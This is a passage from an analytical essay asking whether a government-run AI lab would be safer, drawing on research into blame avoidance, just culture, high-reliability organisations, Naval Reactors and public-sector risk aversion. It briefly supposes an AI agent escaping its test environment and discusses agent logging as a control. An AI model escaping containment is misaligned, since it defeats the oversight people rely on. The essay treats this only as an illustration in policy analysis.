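The Child Support Agency was a case of the second kind. Newspapers ran shocking stories about single mothers living in poverty because of its mistakes, and its chief executive had to resign, but no minister resigned. By convention, British ministers resign only over their own wrongdoing, and they changed jobs so often that four people held the post responsible for the agency in 2005 alone. In the United States, the health secretary resigned in April 2014, six months after the government launched healthcare.gov, a health insurance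 website that crashed because too many people visited it. These two cases can't show that institutions made the difference, because political importance could also explain it. The website was central to President Obama's main domestic policy, while the child support system mattered to far fewer voters.

Hinterleitner compared nine cases from the three European countries and found that institutions also influence how far governments respond to public anger. Supporters of a state lab would therefore have to show that, in the country that runs it, failure would end the careers of the people who approve launches. If blame usually stopped at the chief executive, a minister pressing her to release sooner would have little to fear.

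### Procedures that are easy to defend

Policy strategies may be the most dangerous for an AI lab, because they determine which tests people run and what they write down. The most familiar is following a protocol. When British police and probation officers began managing registered sex offenders, they adopted written checklists for assessing risk. The stated purpose was to improve decisions, but many officers told Hood and Rothstein that the checklists also gave officials a defence if someone reoffended.

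Local officials also protected themselves by rating many people as high risk. This put a heavier burden on the councils and housing bodies that dealt with these people. A few councils refused to house them, and the government had to create secure accommodation inside a prison. If the staff of a state AI lab rated every model as high risk to protect themselves, the rating would no longer help anyone decide which models needed the most testing.

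A state lab would probably ask its staff for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An employee trying to find out whether a model was dangerous would look hardest at the weakest step in the argument, but one trying to protect herself in an inquiry would use the standard tests that every other lab used. She might also leave out a strange result that one engineer saw once and couldn't reproduce, because she couldn't explain it to a committee.

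Hood uses "herding" to mean staying with the group so that no one person stands out. In the 1990s a British government department reviewed its expert panel on air pollution and proposed publishing minutes without naming who had said what, because full openness might make the experts less candid. That is a reasonable worry, but leaving out the names also protects each expert from blame for the panel's advice. A state lab's release committee could go further and record only a unanimous verdict, so nobody outside would know that a member had objected.

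Officials can also avoid blame by leaving decisions about risk to individuals. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into some British homes from the ground. At the time of Hood and Rothstein's study, the government published radon levels by area but not by house. Sellers had no duty to test, and buyers had to look out for themselves. A state lab could similarly give hospitals a model with a notice telling users to check every answer. The blame for a wrong answer would then fall on a nurse who had no time to check it.

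Finally, officials can avoid blame by not acting. British authorities collected little or no information on benzene in the air for about twenty years after scientists identified it as a cause of cancer. At a state AI lab, the most worrying form of inaction would be not running a test because someone would have to record the result.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, a dangerous model has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a test would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. An official gains 5 if she launches and there is no catastrophe, and nothing if she holds the model back. If she tests, she will launch only if the model passes, so her average payoff is 3.5. If she launches without testing, there is a 6% chance of a catastrophe, and her loss then depends on how much people blame her for not knowing the danger. If they blame her as much as if she had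 known, she loses 100, her average payoff is −1.3, and she will test. If they accept that nobody knew and she loses only 10, her average payoff is 4.1 and she will skip the test, as she will whenever her loss would be below 20. If society gains 100 from a launch without a catastrophe and loses 10,000 from a catastrophe, testing is worth 70 to society and launching without testing is worth −506.

Drinking water is the best real example of this. Before 1989 public bodies supplied most of it, and industry and government officials told Hood and Rothstein that they had at first assumed they were meeting the European pesticide limit, so extensive monitoring seemed unnecessary. When researchers showed that the assumption was wrong, ministers tried to get the limit relaxed. They also formally told suppliers that they could ignore it as long as they met the government's own health-based limits.

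After privatisation, the water companies had to test for pesticides and publish the results. They spent about £2 billion on meeting the limit and generally met it by the time of the study. Hood and Rothstein attribute the change to the government no longer having an interest in keeping pesticide levels obscure. In this case, public ownership had made the authorities less willing to look for a problem. Critics fear the same from a government that both builds AI and judges its safety.

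The comparison is imperfect. The European limit was precautionary, so ministers may have been right that most of the breaches were harmless. The new testing rules arrived with the change of ownership, so it is hard to say which had more effect. The water companies were also monopolies that could pass the whole cost on to their customers. Food companies, which had competitors, resisted publishing pesticide test results for their products, and private AI companies probably resemble them more than water companies in this respect.

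### What officials do when outsiders can look

Requiring a state lab to publish more might not counter blame avoidance. Hood (2007), in *What happens when transparency meets blame-avoidance?*, argues that when demands for openness conflict with officials' wish to escape blame, those demands can have no effect, cause side effects or produce the opposite of what was intended.

Hood and Rothstein give examples of all three. European governments had to report on pesticides in drinking water, but some delayed for several years, so the European Commission learned very little. Some councils refused to house sex offenders, a side-effect of registration, which had made officials easier to blame for what released offenders did. The reverse-effect Hood and Rothstein warn of is that organisations may respond to scrutiny by splitting up responsibilities. Each part can then be more open than before while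 the whole becomes harder for an outsider to understand.

Even real openness can leave room to avoid blame. From 1999 the British government named the shops and suppliers whose food it had tested for pesticides, after previously keeping them anonymous. But it gave them at least eight weeks' notice and published only once a year, so a company could say it had fixed the problem long ago. Hood and Rothstein also list falsifying data as a possible response. They didn't find it in the three cases they studied in detail, but others had found it in nuclear and chemical safety.

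A rule that a state AI lab must report every serious incident to Congress could fail in the same ways. Staff might send reports too vague to use, or stop running experiments that could produce an incident. Engineers might also start raising worries by phone instead of in writing, and the lab's own managers would then know less than they did before the rule. It is uncertain how likely this is, because the evidence comes from a few British cases and Hood and Rothstein call their conclusions tentative. But only a minority of what they saw was full and simple compliance, and they think it would be dangerous to design regulation that relies on it.

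### Whether paper trails prevent accidents anyway

Supporters of a state lab can reply that when an official writes something down to protect herself, she still leaves a record that others can use. The shared files on sex offenders gave police and social workers information they had rarely exchanged before. Even if the government made councils responsible for benzene to shift the blame, the councils had to plan for their own areas while the government published the pollution figures. Hood himself thinks fear of blame can do good, partly by stopping people from bending safety rules. Frances Kelsey's case against thalidomide also rested on gaps in the company's paperwork.

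Blame avoidance is also hard to prove. Boerbaitz points out in *The Blame Game*, a review with the same title as the book, that researchers can rarely observe why officials did something. A director who sets up an advisory board might want to spread the blame, get better advice, or both. Checklists and committees at a state lab therefore wouldn't show that its staff were only protecting themselves, and a board created for a selfish reason could still catch a dangerous model.

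This is a good reply to the claim that defensive procedures are always useless. It works best where people have seen the dangers many times and can put them on a checklist. It works less well for frontier AI, where the worst danger may be one that nobody has listed, and an engineer who noticed it would have to depart from the protocol to report it. It also doesn't address tests that nobody ran, which leave no paper trail.

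A safety procedure can prevent an accident only if it is possible to fail it. An inspector at a state lab could ask when the safety case process last stopped or delayed a launch. If it never had, after dozens of models, either all the models were safe or the staff had learned to write safety cases that pass. The inspector would have to run some of the tests herself to find out which.

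## The case that the result depends on what officials are blamed for

Blame can also make people act more safely. In *The Blame Game*, Hood argues that it can help to establish who is responsible for what. Fear of blame could therefore make a state lab more or less safe, depending on what its staff are blamed for. It helps if they expect trouble for taking reckless shortcuts or hiding bad results, but does harm if they expect trouble for reporting those results to their managers.

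Suppose an engineer makes a mistake that lets an AI agent out of its test environment for an hour, and nobody else notices. If she reports it, the lab will punish her, a harm to her of 50. If she says nothing and somebody finds out, she will lose her career, a harm of 100. She is better off reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. If the punishment were a mild reprimand, a harm of 5, she would be better off reporting whenever the chance was above 5%.

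The lab could also log everything its agents do, so that concealment would almost certainly be discovered. Punishing it with more than the loss of a career would require a criminal court.

### Just culture

Safety specialists use the term "just culture" for an organisation that punishes recklessness but not honest error. The psychologist James Reason helped popularise it in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He opposed a blanket amnesty because he thought staff would see it as unfair when a colleague had done something outrageous.

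David Marx, an engineer who adapted the idea for hospitals, separates human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness. At a state AI lab, an engineer who types the wrong command has made an error, and her manager should console her and fix the software that accepted it. An engineer who skips a containment check because her whole team does, and who no longer sees the danger, needs coaching, and the team needs a reason to stop. An engineer who knows the check matters and turns it off to meet a deadline deserves punishment.

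Marx's scheme judges the choice a person made and ignores how much harm followed. Politicians and newspapers usually judge by the harm instead. If the mistyped command caused a disaster and the disabled check did not, a congressional hearing would blame the engineer who mistyped the command. A state lab could therefore have a just culture internally and lose it the first time an accident became public.

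Honest errors can also be hard to tell from reckless ones. Reason recommended asking whether another person with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation. That test protects people from unfair blame, but it would also excuse any dangerous habit that every lab shared. Sidney Dekker, who writes on accident investigation, thinks it matters more who decides which errors are reckless. Staff at a state lab might trust a panel of fellow engineers to decide, but still hide their mistakes from a minister's office. Protected reporting systems, which accept reports of errors without punishing the sender, depend on the same trust.

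### High-reliability organisations and normal accidents

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. They spent time with air traffic controllers, an electricity company and the crews of US Navy aircraft carriers. According to high-reliability theory, which grew out of this work, a well-run organisation can prevent almost all serious accidents. Its leaders put safety first, build in backups, train staff constantly, and let the person nearest a problem make decisions in an emergency, whatever that person's rank.

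A standard example comes from the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson. A sailor lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in, and reported the loss. The ship sent every plane in the air to land bases until the crew found the tool. The next day, the sailor's superiors commended him at a ceremony on deck for admitting his mistake.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. He had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open while a control room light led the operators to think it had closed. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Thousands of AI agents working on shared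 code at machine speed would probably fit his description.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Both theories could explain why no accidental nuclear war had happened, since Perrow also expected such disasters to be rare. Sagan therefore searched military records for close calls and compared what he found with each theory's more detailed predictions.

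| Question | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Do backups help? | Yes, they make up for parts and people that fail | They add complexity, hide faults and tempt people to take more risk |
| Can safety come first? | Yes, if leaders want it to | It always competes with other goals |
| Does strict discipline help? | Yes, it makes people act reliably | It can also breed secrecy and cover-ups |
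| Do organisations learn from mistakes? | Yes, through trial and error and simulation | Often not, because people deny responsibility and misreport what happened |

Sagan found far more close calls than he had expected. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which was probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm. Pilots there believed war had started and ran to fighters carrying nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them.

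In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland. The crew's job was to watch the early-warning radar there, so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken phone line if the base went silent. If the plane had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both at once and might have mistaken the accident for an attack, so the backup had created a new way for a war to start by accident.

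Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better, and part of his explanation is about blame. Commanders had careers and budgets to protect, so it suited them to blame accidents on the people on the spot rather than admit that the system was badly designed. A state lab that dismissed the engineer nearest to each accident would also miss flaws in the design of its system.

La Porte replied that his group had never claimed that organisations could be free of error. The close calls can also be read as successes, since somebody did stop the planes at Volk Field. But Sagan studied a disciplined state organisation whose members hid problems and took shortcuts even though they knew that a mistake could kill millions. Supporters of a state lab cannot assume that its staff would do better just because the stakes are high.

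### Naval Reactors

Their best example is the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, usually called Naval Reactors. Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, built it up from the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. The programme designs and oversees the reactors that drive American submarines and aircraft carriers. By its own count, these have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident. Some versions of a state AI lab would resemble Naval Reactors, where government officials set the technical standards and a contractor runs the two main laboratories.

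Rickover believed responsibility could belong only to a single person. "You may delegate it, but it is still with you," he said. This rules out most of the agency strategies Hood describes. An engineer at Naval Reactors who approved a design change had to answer for it and could not shift the blame to a committee or a contractor.

Rickover also made problems hard to hide. His representatives in the shipyards and laboratories reported straight to headquarters, and the captains of nuclear ships had to write to him personally. He read carbon copies of the letters his headquarters staff drafted. Examiners still board each ship regularly to question the crew and watch them run drills. Rickover also went to sea on the first trials of most nuclear submarines, so he shared the danger if the engineers had made a mistake.

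In 1982 an executive order set the director's term at eight years, and Congress later wrote this into law. Many senior officials move on much sooner, as the British ministers in charge of the Child Support Agency did, and their successors have to deal with the results of any shortcuts. A director who stays for eight years is more likely to deal with them herself.

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 presented Naval Reactors as a model for NASA. It reported that the programme's managers asked for minority opinions, and that when nobody offered one, they considered it their job to look for flaws. The programme had also taught thousands of its people about the 1986 Challenger disaster, although that was another agency's failure.

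The record has blemishes. In 1963 the submarine Thresher sank with 129 men on board. The leading explanation is that a pipe failed, flooding caused the reactor to shut down, and the boat could not drive itself back to the surface. Naval Reactors doesn't count this as a reactor accident. The programme also regulates its own reactors, without a licence from the civilian nuclear regulator. Its claim to have had no reactor accidents is probably true, because a serious radiation leak in a foreign port would be hard to conceal, but outsiders can't check all the evidence for it.

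Some sailors have faked compliance under Rickover's system too, but inspectors and colleagues caught them. In 2007 an inspection revealed that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped daily checks of the reactor's cooling water and faked the records. In 2014 the Navy discovered that dozens of sailors at a training site had cheated on a qualifying exam, after a sailor who was offered the answers reported it.

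Public ownership can't explain the programme's success, because the Soviet Navy also belonged to the state. In 1961 the reactor on its submarine K-19 lost its cooling. Eight men died of radiation sickness within weeks, and the authorities ordered the survivors to keep quiet. Both navies were building nuclear submarines for the same arms race, so the difference probably had more to do with engineering standards and how each navy treated bad news.

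It would still be hard to copy Rickover's methods at a state AI lab. His engineers understood the physics of a reactor and could specify in advance what would make it unsafe, and the basic design changed slowly. Nobody can yet write such a specification for a frontier model, and its developer may replace the model within a year. Rickover also had strong support in Congress, which helped him resist admirals who wanted ships sooner. A government could copy the eight-year term and the inspectors fairly easily, but it could not count on finding someone like him to run the lab.

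### Psychological safety

Rickover frightened many of the people who worked for him, so his programme does little to support the case for gentle management. The experiment with 315 managers in UC Riverside's *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (2025) tested the gentler approach. Its scenarios gave managers some options that served their own interests and some that served the organisation's, and the managers rated how likely they were to choose each one on a scale from 1 to 4.

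Artinger and colleagues found that an authentic leader could make up for a lack of psychological safety, but made no further difference in teams that already had it. They estimated that defensive decisions cost the organisation opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue, though they call this a first estimate.

The managers said what they would do in hypothetical situations, and the main loss the researchers measured was missed opportunities, which are closer to false delays than to false approvals. The experiment is therefore better evidence that frightened managers waste money than that they hide dangers.

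Managers can raise psychological safety by holding regular one-to-one meetings with their staff. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2025), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, ran a randomised trial in which they encouraged managers to do this. Meetings about what employees needed increased psychological safety, but meetings about getting tasks done helped only where psychological safety was already moderate. The head of a state lab could hold such meetings without a new law or much money, but her staff would still have to worry about the people above her.

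### Italy's shield for officials

Italy has tried to reduce that worry by law. Its Court of Auditors can order officials to personally repay money that their decisions cost the state, but since the 1990s only for losses they caused on purpose or through gross negligence. The Constitutional Court upheld that limit in 1998, reasoning that fear of liability should not slow down the administration.

Battini and Decarolis (2019), in *L'amministrazione si difende*, use the term "defensive administration" for officials acting to protect themselves from liability, by analogy with doctors who order needless tests to avoid being sued. In one case, a commissioner was in charge of works to stop the Bisagno river from flooding Genoa, and a company challenged the award of the contract in court. The judge let the works go ahead, but if the company eventually won, the commissioner might have had to pay its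 compensation himself. To protect himself, he waited for the final ruling, and the works stopped for about three years. In October 2014 the river flooded and a man died.

To show that such fears are widespread, Battini and Decarolis looked at the insurance that Italian officials can buy against these claims. Since 2008 public bodies have not been allowed to buy it for them, so officials pay for their own policies. Most premiums are between €200 and €700 a year. The researchers also compared how often the Court convicted officials in each region with how long public works there took to get from a finished design to a call for bids. They found a small link between convictions and delay, but it may exist because regions with more convictions are worse run.

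*Indagine sull'amministrazione difensiva* (Battini and Decarolis, 2020) surveyed 538 officials who managed public contracts. The officials reported that 30% to 50% of decisions were defensive, but only 10% to 20% chose the defensive option when given scenarios. They may have chosen the answers that made them look good, or officials may exaggerate how common defensive decisions are.

In July 2020, during the pandemic, the government introduced a "shield" that suspended officials' liability for gross negligence when they acted, but not when they failed to act. An official could still have to pay for carelessly leaving a good contract unsigned, but not for carelessly signing a bad one. The government wanted to get money spent, and for flood defences this was sensible. At a state AI lab, the same rule would push officials towards launching. If a shield cut an official's loss from a disaster from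 100 to 10, the highest chance of disaster she would accept would rise from 4.8% to 33%.

Parliament extended the shield to the end of 2025 and then replaced it with a law that took its final form in January 2026. The new law formally restored liability for gross negligence, as the national fire service notes (Vigili del Fuoco, 2026), although L'Indipendente's *Corte dei conti, la riforma è legge* (2025) says it made the shield permanent. But the law defines gross negligence narrowly, as a "manifest" breach of the rules or a similar failing, and normally caps what an official must pay at 30% of the loss or two years' salary, whichever is lower. Officials can also ask the Court to check some decisions in advance, and if it does not answer in time, the law treats its silence as consent.

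Lawyers' early reactions were mostly about money. Rebecchi (2026), a regional prosecutor, wrote in *Relazione del Procuratore regionale Paolo Luigi Rebecchi* that the law had already affected which damages claims were possible and how large they could be. Rivosecchi (2026), a professor of constitutional law, calls liability for gross negligence an essential tool for protecting public money and good administration. It is much harder to tell whether Italian officials now make better decisions, partly because the pandemic and a large inflow of European recovery money changed public spending at the same time.

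A state lab could adopt the protection for honest mistakes, but treating officials' silence as approval would be as dangerous there as the sixty-day rule was in the thalidomide case.

### Britain's duty of candour

Britain is trying to make concealment riskier for officials. A crush at Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield in 1989 killed 97 Liverpool football fans. The police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans, and the full story did not come out until an independent panel reported in 2012. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, would put officials under a legal duty to tell the truth to inquiries, inquests and similar investigations, even when the truth damages them.

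The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe a duty that would require officials to come forward with information relevant to an inquiry, without waiting to be asked. When the inquiry directed them to help, they would have to provide evidence, point out what was especially important and correct any errors. Anyone who broke the duty in order to obstruct an inquiry could go to prison for up to two years. A separate offence would cover officials who seriously mislead the public, intentionally or recklessly.

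The duty would also apply to some private companies. The ministry's example is a firm that supplies a public body with faulty software, as in the Post Office scandal, where errors in an accounting system led courts to convict hundreds of people who ran post offices. A contractor that built models for a state AI lab could fall under the same clause.

The government introduced the bill in September 2025, but a dispute over whether it should apply to spies delayed it. The House of Commons approved it unanimously on 14 July 2026. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, expected it to become law within weeks, once the House of Lords had agreed, but it was still in the Lords in early December. *The Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, a page by the law reform charity JUSTICE, lists a briefing for the report stage that month, when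 peers debate amendments. JUSTICE supports the bill but wants to make it easier to convict someone of misleading the public by removing the need to prove that the lie did actual harm.

The threat of prison would change the incentives for the engineer whose agent escaped, but only after an inquiry had begun. The duty would not require her to report a near miss in her day-to-day work. The bill would also make public bodies adopt codes of ethics that include candour, which might help, but such duties can weaken in practice. English hospitals have had a legal duty since 2014 to tell patients when treatment has seriously harmed them. When the government consulted on it a decade later, some respondents complained that hospitals treated it as a box-ticking exercise.

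The bill would be weakest if the government put its AI lab inside an intelligence agency. Most people who work for the intelligence services would not have to come forward to an inquiry themselves. If the inquiry asked for secret information, they would give it to the head of their service. The head would then have to pass it on, unless someone had applied to restrict its disclosure or asked a minister to set up a more formal inquiry. An engineer with evidence that a launch had been reckless might therefore have to give it to the person who had approved the launch.

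## Are public employees more risk-averse than private ones?

Officials might be cautious because their jobs punish failure, or because cautious people choose to become officials. The difference matters for a state AI lab because a government that took over an AI company could impose new rules within months, but the staff would still be people who had chosen to join a startup.

Government jobs are usually more secure than private ones and their pay varies less, so economists expect them to appeal most to people who dislike risk. Researchers have tested this by comparing public and private employees' choices about seat belts, lottery tickets, property and hypothetical epidemics. Most have found that public employees are somewhat more cautious, but some experiments have found no difference.

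### Studies that found a difference

*Are Public Sector Workers More Risk Averse Than Private Sector Workers?* (Bellante and Link, 1981) used a 1972 survey of 3,643 working Americans who headed a household. It scored each person's caution from 0 to 9, based on things such as whether they wore a seat belt, smoked, drank, and had car and health insurance. The most cautious people were about seven percentage points more likely to work for the government than the least cautious.

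This is a small effect for a comparison between the two ends of the scale. Bellante and Link also admit that the score may partly reflect what people could afford. Government jobs came with better benefits, so some public employees may have scored as cautious simply because their employer gave them health insurance.

Buurman, Delfgaauw and colleagues (2012), in *Public Sector Employees*, measured risk aversion more directly. In 2000 a Dutch research organisation thanked people for filling in a questionnaire by offering them a choice of a gift certificate, a national lottery ticket or a donation to charity, each worth 25 guilders (about €11). Among the 2,662 employees in the sample, 48% of those in the private sector chose the lottery ticket, compared with 35% in the public sector.

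Part of this gap reflects who works in each sector. Women chose the ticket less often than men, and 42% of the public employees were women, compared with 18% of the private ones. Controlling for sex, age, education, income and family reduced the gap from 12.8 percentage points to 6.6.

This study has the advantage that people were choosing something they would actually receive. But national lotteries usually pay out less in prizes than they take in from tickets, so even someone who didn't mind risk would do better with the gift certificate. The gap may therefore mean that private employees are fonder of gambling, not that public employees turn down good bets. The study's public sector also included schools, hospitals and nursing homes, and a nurse's choice of gift is weak evidence of how a government official would judge a new AI model.

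*Risk aversion and public sector employment* (Chang, 2023) tracked how 6,276 employees in South Korea divided their wealth between property and financial assets from 2000 to 2017. Property was the safer choice over that period, since monthly returns on shares varied about sixteen times as much. People who began their careers in the public sector held about 68% of their wealth in property, compared with about 63% for those who began in the private sector.

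This was most of what these people owned, unlike an €11 gift. But Chang included bank deposits in financial assets, so someone who kept all her savings in the bank would count as bolder than someone who spent them on a flat. Banks may also lend more readily to people with secure government jobs, who could then buy homes sooner. Chang looked at stock-market investments separately and found that public employees held less of those too, which partly answers these doubts.

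### Studies that found little or no difference

Some of the apparent difference may come from how officials see themselves. Tepe and Prokop (2018), in *Are Future Bureaucrats More Risk Averse?*, gave students of public administration, business and law a series of lottery choices with real money. The public administration students described themselves as more risk-averse than the others did, but their choices were no more cautious.

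Students are only a stand-in for officials, but actual public employees showed a similar split. *Are Public Employees and People with High Public Service Motivation Risk-Averse?* (Hayashi, Morikawa and colleagues, 2022) found that public employees called themselves cautious but chose like everyone else from a standard list of safer and riskier lotteries. They were, however, more "temperate", meaning more reluctant to add one risk to another. A temperate lab director might refuse to start a dangerous experiment in the week her engineers were moving the model to a new data centre.

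Chang cites an experiment that suggests the opposite. In it, 150 public and 150 private managers in the United States imagined that a disease was about to kill 600 people, and chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same average result. Some read that the certain option would save 200 people. The others read that 400 people would die, which is the same outcome.

| How the experiment described the options | Public managers who gambled | Private managers who gambled |
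|---|---|---|
| As lives saved | 24% | 28% |
| As deaths | 77% | 64% |

Public and private managers both gambled far more when they read about deaths, as people in this experiment usually do. The public managers gambled more than the private ones, but the difference is only weakly significant, and each figure is based on about 75 people. In two other tasks, choosing a contractor and choosing new software, the public managers were no more attached to the existing arrangement than the private ones, and sometimes less.

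This should worry anyone who expects officials to be cautious by temperament. Suppose a state lab had a model that could help doctors but might also help someone make a weapon. The director might refuse to gamble on a launch if her staff described it as a chance to save lives, but agree to it if they told her that patients would die during a delay.

### How large the difference is

Weißmüller (2021), in *Publicness and Micro-Level Risk Behaviour*, asked 400 German adults to imagine investing millions of euros for an organisation. She told a random half that it was a public institution and the other half that it was a private firm. Each person then made 30 choices between a certain amount and a chance of a larger one, and 27 between money now and more money later. The type of organisation made no measurable difference to their choices.

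However, 82 of the participants were civil servants in real life, and they were more cautious than the rest whichever organisation they imagined. To measure this, Weißmüller used a formula for what a gamble is worth to someone:

value = prize ÷ (1 + h × odds against winning)

Here h measures how much a person dislikes risk, and someone indifferent to risk has an h of 1. If the chance of winning €100 is 50%, the odds against winning are 1, so someone with an h of 1 would value the gamble at €50 and someone with an h of 3 would value it at €25.

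After controlling for age, sex and a few other traits, Weißmüller found that civil servants discounted risky rewards about 1.5 times as steeply as private employees. In her illustration, the average civil servant would swap a 50% chance of €100 for a certain €24.69, compared with €34.96 for the average private employee. Both sums are far below the gamble's expected value of €50, so the private employees were strongly risk-averse too.

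The same figures imply that the civil servant would give up a certain €50 for a chance of €100 only if that chance were at least about 75%. The private employee would need a chance of about 65%.

Incentives can produce a much larger difference than that. In the earlier example, the founder would accept up to a 67% chance of failure and the official only 4.8%, although neither disliked risk itself. The payoffs are invented, but the example suggests that a government wanting a cautious lab should worry more about what it rewards than about the temperament of the people it hires.

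The civil servants in Weißmüller's study were also more patient, which slightly supports the idea that a government would wait longer than a company. They would accept €78.98 today instead of €100 in a hundred days, while private employees would accept €62.24. But this difference appeared for only one of the three reward sizes she tested. Participants' pay did not depend on their choices, and reading a short description of a public institution is very different from working in one that Congress might investigate.

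### Whether government attracts cautious people or makes them cautious

If public employees are more cautious, there are two likely explanations. One is selection, in which cautious people apply for government jobs and stay in them. The other is socialisation, in which the job gradually makes people cautious through training, colleagues and seeing what happens to those who make mistakes. If selection is the explanation, a new state lab would be as cautious as the people it hired, whereas socialisation would in time make even former startup engineers careful.

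Most of the evidence favours selection, meaning that risk-averse people choose public jobs. In *Risk Aversion and Sorting into Public Sector Employment*, Pfeifer (2011) combined a large German household survey with questionnaires he gave to students. He found that people who disliked risk were more likely to choose the public sector, and that their feelings about career risk and unemployment mattered more than their general attitude to risk. He also found that private employers paid risk-takers more but public employers did not, which gives risk-takers another reason to avoid public jobs.

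Someone who joins the civil service because she is afraid of losing her job may be no more worried than anyone else about a dangerous AI model. That would weaken the argument that risk-averse employees would make a state lab safer.

Chang's South Korean data allowed a test of both explanations. If government work made people cautious, the gap between the two groups should have grown with experience, but it was there at the start of their careers and stayed about the same. The 697 people who moved from the public to the private sector still seemed to prefer safer assets, though the evidence for this is weak. The 683 who moved into the public sector were not measurably more cautious than other private employees, and they held more in the stock market. This second group is the closest match in these studies to AI engineers who find themselves working for the state.

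Buurman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they offered Dutch employees a lottery ticket as one of their choices. New public employees were already less likely than private ones to choose the ticket, and their years in the job made no significant difference. But the study surveyed each person only once, so it couldn't show whether individuals had changed over time.

*Individual Risk Aversion and Public Sector Socialization* (Lee, Wang and Tai, 2026) uses a German survey that followed the same people between 2008 and 2018 to test whether working in the public sector makes people more risk-averse. It compares each person with themselves in other years, so differences in character or upbringing between people can't explain the result. After controlling for total years worked, years in the public sector made no difference to risk aversion. There was a hint that very long public careers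 made people slightly more cautious, but the effect was small, and in further tests people's attitudes stayed much the same over time.

A government could not count on making bold engineers cautious just by employing them. Even if the small effect in the German data is real, it builds up over a long career, and a state lab might make its most dangerous decisions within a few years of opening.

### What the workplace adds

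People can act more cautiously at work without becoming more cautious in general. An engineer who climbs mountains at weekends might still collect three signatures before restarting a server if her boss publicly blamed the last person who didn't.

For *Risk Culture in Public and Private Organizations* (1998), Bozeman and Kingsley asked managers whether their colleagues and bosses took risks and encouraged others to. According to Chang, they found little difference between the two sectors. The type of organisation mattered more. Weißmüller reports that an organisation was more likely to discourage risk if it had a lot of red tape, little independence from politicians, and only a weak link between performance and promotion.

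Chen and Bozeman (2012), in *Organizational Risk Aversion*, found that managers saw more risk aversion in government than in non-profit organisations. They attributed the difference mainly to how much trust managers had and to formal rules that made it hard to reward good staff or remove bad ones. A government can change such rules much faster than it can change people's personalities. It might well want to exempt a state lab from civil-service rules to attract talented engineers, but the lab could then lose some of the caution those rules encourage.

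The best evidence about defensive decisions is still the survey of German public managers by Artinger and colleagues, in which about a quarter of the most important decisions were partly defensive. The questionnaire measured how teams treated failure with statements such as "It is safe to take a risk in this team" and another that anyone who made an error would be well advised to hide it. Managers whose teams handled failure well reported fewer defensive decisions, even after the researchers allowed for rank, age, experience and job satisfaction. Managers who spoke up to their own bosses also reported fewer, though that link was weaker. All these factors together explained only about 13% of the variation between managers.

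The managers also described some of their defensive decisions. Of 298 usable examples, 35% involved avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% giving in to pressure from above. One manager expected a senior colleague to do serious damage but kept him to avoid a fight, and parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. Another gave a job to a weaker internal candidate because superiors wanted it.

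Only 9% of the examples involved politics, and most managers did not see lawsuits as an important cause. The managers mostly feared unpleasantness at the office rather than scandals in the newspapers. At a state AI lab, a team leader might let a careless engineer keep access to a model's weights because taking it away would start an argument. Officials' fear of visible failure explains little about decisions like this, which nobody outside the team would see.

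Artinger and colleagues could not draw a random sample. The invitation went to the heads of the administration's sections, who were meant to pass it down through six levels of management, so a manager who expected embarrassing answers could choose not to forward it. The researchers estimate that it reached between 1,500 and 2,700 of roughly 20,000 managers. Of these, 950 replied, which is less than 5% of all managers.

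They also surveyed only one public organisation, so their figures can't show whether officials are more defensive than company managers. The only comparison they have offered is in *Play it safe!* (2019), a Max Planck Institute for Human Development press statement about the survey, which says preliminary findings showed that defensive decisions were even more widespread in private companies. The statement gives no figures for those companies, so this is weak evidence.

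Doctors are another reason to doubt that defensiveness is peculiar to governments. Artinger and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 93% of American doctors admitted to some form of defensive medicine, such as ordering scans that patients didn't need. Most American doctors don't work for the government, and they practise defensive medicine mainly to avoid blame, especially lawsuits. An AI company's staff may already be protecting themselves from their managers, investors and lawyers, so nationalising the company might change whom they fear without making them more defensive.

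### AI researchers and other people's risks

Most of a state lab's technical staff would probably come from AI companies, and they would not have chosen government work for its security. Suppose a government took over a lab and each year replaced a tenth of the remaining original staff with people as cautious as typical public employees. After three years, about 27% of the staff would be new. If the newcomers were 6.6 percentage points less likely to take a gamble than the original staff, as in the Dutch study, the average likelihood across the whole staff would fall by less than two points.

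Lower pay could change the staff faster, because researchers who cared most about money would leave for private rivals. But those who stayed might not be more careful. Some might stay because they wanted to build the world's most powerful model and the government had the most computers.

A state lab might also attract people who want to serve the public, but researchers disagree about whether this public service motivation makes people cautious. Tepe and Prokop found that students with more of it made safer choices in their lotteries. In the disease experiment, however, the managers who gambled when they read about deaths had more of it than those who played safe. Hayashi and colleagues found that the effect depends on the kind of motivation. People committed to public values were more cautious, and people willing to sacrifice themselves were less cautious. People of both kinds might volunteer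 for a national AI project.

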